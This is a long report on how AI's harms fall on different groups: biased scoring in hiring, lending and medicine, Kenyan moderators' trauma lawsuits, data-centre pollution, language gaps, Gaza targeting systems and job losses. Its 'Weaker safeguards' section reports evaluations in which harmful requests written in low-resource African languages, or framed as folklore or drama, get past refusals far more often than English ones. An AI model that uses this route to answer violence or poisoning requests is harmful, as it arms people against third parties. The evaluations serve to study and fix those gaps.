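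In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower ones. These differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite racial gap in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). The models they tested showed little bias when given a bare résumé and an instruction to be fair. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. Removing the signals for race and sex from the models' internal calculations cut the gap to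 under 2.5 points.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues asked language models to judge mortgage applications. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Adding an instruction to use no bias almost eliminated the difference in approvals.

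For *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying each patient's race, income, housing and sexuality. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, lesbian and transgender patients about six or seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. These medical results fit the critics' claim better than the hiring results do.

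Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, but the instability of the results carries over to newer ones. A sentence in the instructions could remove or reverse a gap, so an employer can't tell from a published audit whom its own system will reject.

### Compared with human decisions

Defenders of these systems reply that people are biased too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with white names. That gap is about as large as those An and colleagues measured in language models.

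In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with New York City judges, who had to decide which defendants to release before trial based on each defendant's risk of missing court. The researchers trained the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of past cases to predict that risk. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so they compared judges who saw similar defendants but differed in leniency. They could then check the predictions for people whom lenient judges had released but strict judges would have jailed.

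The researchers estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people without more missed dates. With no racial constraint, the combined Black and Hispanic share of those in jail would have stayed about the same. When the researchers required the algorithm to release every racial group at the same rate, it still cut missed court dates by about 23 percent. Real judges often overrule algorithms, but these simulations show that replacing a human decision with a well-designed algorithm can reduce racial disparities.

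This is a good argument for using some algorithms. It does less to answer the first step of the critics' argument, which is about who bears the harm, not whether people would have caused less of it. If the cost algorithm passed over a Black patient, she was no better off for the fact that a biased doctor might have done the same. Doctors at the hospital in Obermeyer's study could add patients to the programme themselves, but they corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

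Human review can fail even when the reviewers would have chosen fairly on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people pick job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. The Home Office, which is responsible for the British police database, defends its biased algorithm by pointing out that trained officers review every result.

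## Making AI: data workers and people who live near data centres

AI can also harm people who never use it, including the workers who prepare the material that models learn from and the people who live downwind of the power plants that supply data centres.

### Data workers and outsourcing firms

Data labellers mark pictures, recordings and text with the answers a model should learn to give. They might outline every pedestrian in a video, transcribe speech or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Companies use these decisions to train automatic filters, so the two jobs overlap, but some of the harm to moderators would exist without AI because social networks would still need them.

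AI companies usually buy this work from an outsourcing firm. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for a filter that OpenAI later used in ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that its fee also covered managers, offices and benefits, and that labellers could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

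This arrangement makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an injury. Meta, which owns Facebook, denies that it employed the people who moderated Facebook from Sama's office. The arrangement also means a client can end many jobs by ending one contract. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing work for Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

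### The Kenyan moderators' cases

Sama once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who, within weeks of starting, recognized friends in the content he was reviewing. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that another moderator told the court that on his first day he watched Boko Haram militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them with machetes. The moderators who are suing say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. They say their medical cover was as low as 50,000 shillings (about $390) and did not include dedicated psychiatrists. Meta and its contractors deny the claims and say that professionals looked after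 the moderators' mental health.

Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the moderators for the lawsuit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that he had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them and that most cases were severe. Many had left the job at least a year earlier. All 144 were claimants who volunteered for the assessment, and Kanyanya had no comparison group, so his results cannot show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. But the results are strong evidence of serious illness in a large group of workers, and the material they moderated is an obvious cause.

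The legal fight has lasted more than four years. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. In 2023 a larger group sued over the loss of their jobs. Meta had by then decided to move the work to another contractor, Majorel, and the workers say they were blacklisted, according to Computer Weekly. Mediation failed in October 2023. In September 2024 an appeal court ruled that Kenyan courts could hear both cases. ABC News reported that 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion.

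The latest major ruling came in April 2026. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the labour court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination, but had not yet set a hearing date. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing.

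A newer lawsuit concerns AI more directly. In August 2026, 30 people who had labelled data for Meta through Sama asked a Kenyan court for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. According to Muthoni, they say they had to sort sexual and violent recordings, including some of children, and that part of the material came from Meta's camera glasses. They also say that Sama showed them a confidentiality agreement when they objected and dismissed them after the press learned of the project.

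Workers in other countries make similar complaints. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights organization Equidem interviewed moderators and labellers in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. It documented dozens of cases of psychological harm, including depression, insomnia and suicidal thoughts. Many workers were afraid to talk about their jobs, even to their families, because they had signed confidentiality agreements. This fear makes a representative survey difficult, and people who agree to an interview may be worse off than those who don't.

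The work injures people in rich countries too. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who had repeatedly watched beheadings and child abuse, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). More than 11,000 people were eligible, an average of under $5,000 each. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when its work for Meta ended. More than half of them had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Moderators in Nairobi, Barcelona and the United States face much the same hazard, but their situations differ most clearly in pay, treatment and the chance of compensation.

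### Why people take the jobs

The moderator who watched the Boko Haram killings said he found the job on a recruitment website and that nobody warned him at the interview about what he would see. He stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. His account fits a labour market where educated young people have few other job offers and migrants from countries at war may have even fewer.

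Sama and Meta answer that the pay is good by local standards. In statements collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama cited its "competitive salaries" and Meta said it required its partners to offer "industry-leading pay". Perrigo's figures only modestly support this claim. OpenAI's labellers took home between slightly less and about a third more than the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time. A randomized trial of Sama's recruitment in Nairobi, by David Atkin and colleagues at MIT, offers better support. They reported in 2021 that people offered training and a job referral later earned about 40 percent more than a comparison group. But the trial covered ordinary data work, so it cannot show that the extra money makes up for having to watch footage of murders.

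Moderators would still bear the psychological harm even if they all earned more than they could elsewhere. Higher pay is a reason not to abolish the jobs, and moderators are asking for better conditions and compensation. It is less clear that they chose the risk freely, because they could weigh the pay against the danger only if someone had told them about the danger first.

Data work is also spreading to better-off people. The recruitment company Mercor said in 2025 that it paid professionals such as doctors and lawyers an average of more than $85 an hour to train AI models. Most American data workers earn far less. TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) and found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance.

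### Gas turbines around Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines the size of trucks. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. In Boxtown, a few miles away, 90 percent of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide*. Residents there already lived near heavy industry.

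xAI started the turbines without an air permit. The county health department accepted that temporary equipment did not need one for its first year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines from the air, and thermal images showed that 33 were running. The department permitted 15 that July. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later ruled that xAI had used the 35 turbines illegally, the Center for Health Journalism reports.

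Measurements of air pollution have given conflicting results. The city of Memphis paid for tests on two days in June 2025, which found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants. The law centre objected that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings from before and after Colossus opened, and told Time that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide immediately around the site had risen by 79 percent. Two days of testing could easily miss a day of high pollution, but satellites measure the whole column of air above a place, and peak levels are a poor guide to what people breathe on average. Neither set of measurements shows how many residents became ill.

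The main lawsuit is about xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, which runs partly on turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Southaven is a racially mixed suburb that is much richer than Boxtown. The civil rights organization NAACP sued, alleging that xAI had installed and run dozens of these turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

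The US government took xAI's side. In October 2026 a judge refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government may end the suit, as Moltzen reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean air plan. The case can go forward, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

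### From electricity to a health cost

Most data centres take their power from the grid, so the people who breathe the resulting pollution may live hundreds of miles away. Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues elsewhere have tried to work out who those people are. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*, estimated the cost in several steps:

1. They started with the electricity that US data centres use in each state, about 176 terawatt-hours nationally in 2023.
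2. They assigned data centres a share of power plants' emissions that matched their share of electricity use. They then added emissions from diesel backup generators, which they assumed to be 10 percent of what permits allow.
3. They entered the emissions into COBRA, an EPA model that estimates how wind and chemistry change the air in every county.
4. COBRA then used earlier studies of air pollution to estimate the extra deaths, asthma symptoms and lost workdays.
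5. They converted these effects into dollars and divided each county's total by its number of households.

The revised paper estimates the health cost for 2023 at 433 deaths and $6.7 billion, or about $47 per household. Power plants accounted for 92 percent of the dollar cost and backup generators for the rest. The total is about 1.3 percent of the health cost of all fuel burned in US power plants, factories and buildings, but the paper projects that it will reach between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion in 2028. Fortune reports a $25 billion estimate by the economist Nicholas Muller, which also includes damage from greenhouse gases. He notes that most of the greenhouse gas damage will fall on future generations.

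The burden is very uneven. Han and colleagues found that the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average and 200 times the cost in the least-affected county. The 200-fold figure compares two extremes, so it doesn't measure the gap between poor and rich places. In slides for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Ren showed that a fifth of the population bore about half of the burden.

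The original version, which compared the burden with income, projected that the ten worst-affected counties in 2030 would all be in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and all had median incomes below the national one. In Meigs County, Ohio, where the median income is 62 percent of the national figure, the projected cost was $981 per household, about eight months of electricity bills. Coal explains much of this. Some of West Virginia's coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia, and the smoke stays in poorer counties or drifts over others.

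This finding is weaker than it looks. Roughly four-fifths of US counties have a median income below the national one, because rich counties tend to have more people. Ten counties picked at random would all fall below it about one time in ten. The ten in the study have incomes averaging 74 percent of the national figure, which is only somewhat lower than in a typical county. A better test would compare the burden with income across all of the roughly 3,100 counties. COBRA also can't show whether the poorest people within a county breathe the worst air.

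The second step treats data centres as sharing the output of existing plants, but the pollution a new data centre adds depends on which plants generate the extra power. The true cost could be higher than the estimate if utilities keep an old coal plant open to meet the demand, or much lower if they build solar farms.

### Water and electricity bills

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers. In 2020 Google obtained environmental approval for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, in south-west Santiago, Chile. Residents found in the application that the centre could draw 169 litres of groundwater a second. Chile had been in drought for a decade, and they campaigned against the plan. In February 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the approval because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google withdrew the project that September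 and said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

Google had not yet taken the water in Cerrillos, so residents faced an imposed risk, which they had enough legal power to resist. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, which can shift part of the burden from people who share an aquifer to people who live near power plants. Water disputes are also likely to spread in the United States, since nearly 40 percent of its data centres are in areas of high water scarcity, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

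Electricity bills spread the cost more widely. When a utility builds power lines and plants for data centres, it usually recovers the money from all its customers. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research commission, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres were then paying their share, but estimated that their growth could add between $14 and $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's costs by 2040. The upper figure is 1.2 percent of income for a household with $37,000 a year, but about 0.25 percent for one with $178,000, roughly the median in Loudoun County, Virginia.

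Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand had grown faster in recent years, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. This no longer holds when the grid has no spare capacity and new plants cost more than old ones. The Nation's Health reports a projection that data centres could raise power costs by as much as 57 percent in some regions by 2030. It adds that poor families may then have to choose between cooling their homes and buying food or medicine.

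### Rich places with data centres

Companies put data centres in rich places as well as poor ones. Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of them, is among the richest counties in the United States. Data centres pay the county hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes, which has helped it lower the tax rate on homes, but residents still complain about noise, power lines and diesel smoke.

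Han and colleagues' figures show that rich people bear much of the harm from Virginia's backup generators. They estimate that the generators cause 13 to 19 deaths a year and cost $220 million to $300 million. The largest totals are in Montgomery County, Maryland, and Fairfax County, Virginia, both wealthy suburbs of Washington. Of the ten counties with the highest totals, only Baltimore City has a median income below the national one. The ranking doesn't show that each resident is at unusual risk, because these counties' large populations raise their totals.

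Few studies compare the places around data centres with other places. The Center for Health Journalism describes one by Nost and Hampton, who found that people of colour are overrepresented within a mile of the sites they examined, and that the air there is worse than the national average. They covered only about 10 percent of US data centres, so the result may not hold for the rest. Cities also have a larger share of people of colour and dirtier air than the country as a whole. To find out whether companies seek out such neighbourhoods, researchers would have to compare each site with others in the same city that had enough land and power.

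The bigger inequality may be in who is compensated for the harm. Loudoun's residents breathe some diesel smoke, but taxes on data centres also give them better-funded schools. Many of the counties that Han and colleagues rank as worst affected have no large data centre to tax.

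## Differences between countries: language, war, jobs and access

Counties with data centres at least collect taxes from them. Countries that neither build AI nor use it much get less of the benefit, and critics argue that they also bear more of the harm. The evidence supports the critics fairly well on language and access. In war, the harm depends on who is fighting whom. AI is more likely to affect jobs in rich countries, but workers in poor countries who lose their jobs have less to fall back on.

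### Languages with little training data

A language model learns mostly from text on the web, where most of the world's 7,000 or so languages barely appear. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13 percent of the documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5 percent, although almost a fifth of the world's people live in Africa.

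A model trained on few examples of a language learns less of its vocabulary and grammar. It also processes the language less efficiently, because models read text in fragments called tokens, which developers choose by how often they occur in the training data. A common English word is usually one token, while a Yoruba word may take several. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies usually charge developers by the token, so a service in a language with little training data can cost more and work worse.

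Azime and colleagues compiled scores on seven tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. Gemma 3, a smaller model that anyone can download, averaged about 80 in English and 53 across the African languages.

Newer models have closed much of this gap. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on a translated general-knowledge exam as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87 percent. In an earlier Anthropic table, which covers older models and uses a different translation of the exam, Yoruba scores range from 52.7 to 80.3 percent. The exam is multiple-choice, so it tests how well a model understands Yoruba but not how well it writes it. The remaining gap is largest in small, cheap models,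 which clinics and schools with little money are most likely to use.

### Weaker safeguards

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, mainly with English examples, and this training carries over badly to unfamiliar languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even in languages where the models often answered both. This signal was weaker in those languages and less often led to a refusal, which suggests that models can detect a harmful request in an unfamiliar language and still answer it.

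The size of the problem is uncertain. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with requests for help with violence and poisoning. The model refused about 90 percent of them in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. The test probably exaggerates the difference. It detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others presented the request as folklore, history or drama. In addition, the test used only 14 prompts per language.

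*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by government AI safety institutes, found smaller gaps. The institutes gave two older downloadable models prompts in ten languages, and native speakers judged the answers. Safety in every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of the English level. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them into ignoring their rules. On those prompts, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese and Korean as well as in Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

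Many companies add a separate filter that checks a chatbot's answers. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on conversations based on questions from African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. On a scale where 100 means no missed violations and no false alarms, one of the best filters scored 97 in English but 78 when both the conversation and the safety rules were in an African language. The researchers discarded the worst machine translations, but some of the errors may still come from garbled text.

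People who don't speak these languages are also at risk, because anyone can translate a request for a poison recipe into Igala, and the victim could live anywhere. The harm from moderation failures is more local. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's moderation software failed to flag hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray War, and that in the Middle East and North Africa it wrongly flagged posts 77 percent of the time in 2020.

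### AI in war

The best-documented use of AI to choose human targets is in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored almost every adult man in Gaza on how likely he was to be a militant and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The army had accepted the system after a sample check in which it was right about 90 percent of the time.

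The officers said the army preferred to bomb these men at home and, in the first weeks, permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts examine each target independently.

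Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025. The UN human rights office verified 8,119 deaths from the first six months of the war and found that nearly 70 percent were women and children. Most died in residential buildings. This fits the officers' account of strikes on homes, but neither count shows how the army chose its targets. If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked.

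Much of the killing would have been possible without AI. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept and which bombs to use, and analysts could have drawn up a list of targets by hand. The software's main contribution was probably speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day. An army that runs out of targets has to slow down, so a system that keeps supplying them can increase deaths even if each of its recommendations is as accurate as an analyst's.

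A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used drones in 2020 against the retreating troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that one of the weapons used, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, could attack without a data link to its operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or that one had killed anybody, although many journalists described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer says an operator must approve each attack.

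Since then both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An operator usually picks the target first. Most of the people these drones kill are soldiers. Ukraine and Russia aren't usually counted as part of the Global South. People bear this harm because they live or fight in a war zone, and poverty matters mainly because it makes war more likely and escape harder.

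African researchers also worry that armed groups could get these weapons. Segun and colleagues note that such groups in Nigeria and Mali have attacked military bases and might capture AI-enabled equipment. They also note that few African governments' AI plans cover defence.

### Exposure to automation

Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could do or change many of its tasks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed. It divided the exposed jobs into those where AI is likely to assist the worker, such as a judge's, and those where it could more easily replace the worker, such as a telemarketer's. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

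| Countries | Exposed jobs | AI likely to assist | AI could replace | Replaceable share of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% | 55% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% | 69% |

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), using a narrower definition, found that generative AI could affect 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. Both estimates are higher for rich countries because more people there work in offices and fewer do jobs a chatbot cannot do, such as weeding fields or selling vegetables at a roadside. Both predate the AI agents of 2026, so exposure is probably higher now.

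Workers in poorer countries are more vulnerable when AI affects their jobs. *The Next Great Divergence*, a summary of a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report, puts informal work at 88 percent of jobs in India and close to 60 percent in Indonesia. Informal workers usually have no severance pay or unemployment insurance, and a clerk who loses a formal job may have to take informal work. UNDP also estimates that AI could affect women's employment in Asia and the Pacific at nearly twice the rate of men's, since women hold many of the clerical jobs.

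Poor infrastructure doesn't protect these workers much. The ILO and the World Bank found in 2024 that in almost half of the Latin American jobs that AI could make more productive, workers lacked the digital access to use it. That affected about 17 million people. Workers in jobs that AI could automate were more likely to have that access already. A company in Ohio can also replace a call centre in Manila with AI whether or not the agents have good internet at home.

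Fear of automation follows vulnerability more closely than exposure. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed surveys of 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. About 63 percent agreed that AI or robots threatened jobs, and fear was strongest among people with less education. Most of the questions mentioned only robots, which may have led people to think more of factories than offices.

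### Call centres in the Philippines and India

Outsourced office work is the clearest example of jobs in poorer countries that are about as exposed to AI as jobs in rich countries. In the Philippines, the industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and was still growing. IMF researchers estimated that AI could displace about 14 percent of all workers in the country.

AI can help such workers and still threaten their jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and novices improved most. But if the number of problems stays the same, a company with that gain needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work.

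Hiring at India's call-centre and back-office firms already shows signs of slowing. Reuters reported in October 2025 that these firms had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years, compared with 177,000 in 2021–22. The start-up LimeChat told Reuters that its chatbots let clients handle the same number of queries with 80 percent fewer staff, though LimeChat sells the chatbots and has reason to advertise its best results. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT employer, announced more than 12,000 job cuts in 2025 but blamed mismatched skills, not AI. The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the fall in hiring.

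African countries may lose outsourced jobs they would otherwise have gained. Segun and colleagues write that Kenya and Ghana have spent a decade trying to attract outsourced work, and that automation now makes it cheaper for firms in rich countries to keep the work at home. Unemployment figures would not record the jobs lost when, for example, a call centre is never built in Accra. Whether this exclusion could become permanent is a question about catastrophic risk.

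### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the figures for late 2025 at 24.7 and 14.1 percent. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.79, because use grew only somewhat faster in the North than in the South.

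According to UNDP, two in three people use AI tools in some high-income countries, while in many low-income countries the figure is close to 5 percent. But nearly 70 percent of the world's AI users live in developing countries, because most of the world's population lives there.

Money and electricity explain much of the difference in rates of AI use, but language matters too. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training data. Use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, partly because AI models had become better at Asian languages.

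UNDP argues in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that these gaps could reverse the progress of the past half-century, when many poorer countries caught up partly by adopting technology and trading with richer ones. AI gives the largest productivity gains to countries that already have skilled workers, computing power and capable governments. Countries without them are also less able to cope with lost jobs, misinformation and rising demand for energy. If rich countries grow faster as a result, the income gap between rich and poor countries widens even if everyone's income rises.

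This is a forecast, and it depends on whether poorer countries need expensive AI to benefit. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that they don't. It recommends "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks that can work through text messages or voice calls on a basic phone. It cites faster medical screening and better weather forecasts for farmers as gains people already enjoy. But it warns that importing such tools isn't enough, since someone has to adapt them to local languages and institutions.

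### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini*, which Google and its partner Fab AI published in May 2026, provides some of the strongest evidence that AI can help people in a very poor country. The trial involved 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students in these classes worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions. Teachers of the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

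An outside firm wrote the tests. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the comparison classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google & Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing (0.03) to very large (0.49). The comparison classes had no tablets or computers for these lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of new equipment and work in pairs.

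Students who started with higher scores gained more. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in starting score, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 and a student one below only about 0.06. Tools like this could therefore narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap between students in the same classroom. Google & Fab AI acknowledge this and suspect that weak reading and digital skills held some students back.

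### The African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues, a group of African researchers and practitioners, sort AI's dangers, without ranking them, into the three categories of the International AI Safety Report 2025: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as unemployment and environmental damage. Their examples of malicious use include false audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, Ghanaian fraudsters who impersonate relatives to get money, and fake sexual images of women. They also discuss electronic waste, which can poison the people who recycle it.

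African officials, as well as foreign companies, cause some of these harms. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that their governments will use facial recognition against opponents, and Ugandan police say cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

Like Whittaker and Gebru, Segun and colleagues worry that governments' focus on technical safety could draw attention away from social and economic harms. But they also think Africans have too little say in AI safety, and unlike those critics, they ask for a larger African role in it, including an African AI safety institute with enough computing power to test the most advanced models. Of 41 African countries in a global survey, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

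## Harms that do not follow the pattern, and what the records miss

AI also harms well-paid office workers, teenagers from comfortable families and film stars. These cases count against the critics' first premise, that present harms fall mainly on marginalized people. The evidence on both sides may also over-represent people whose troubles reach a reporter or a lawyer.

### Missing office jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million (4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published this estimate in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly held back on hiring rather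 than laid people off. The researchers think AI may be partly responsible, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain the gap.

The workers most exposed to AI are, on average, better off than other workers. Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers whose tasks AI covers most with the 30 percent whose tasks it barely covers. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white, and almost twice as likely to be Asian. Their unemployment rate had not clearly risen. Anthropic measured exposure partly by how people use its own model, and results for smaller groups can depend on that choice. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the estimates for disabled workers ranged from no detectable effect to a clear one, depending on whose usage data was used to measure exposure.

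Age has mattered more than pay so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of workers through payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap.

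AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, part of it opened before ChatGPT was released, and it is smaller in national surveys. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a 12 percent fall in early-career employment in the most exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

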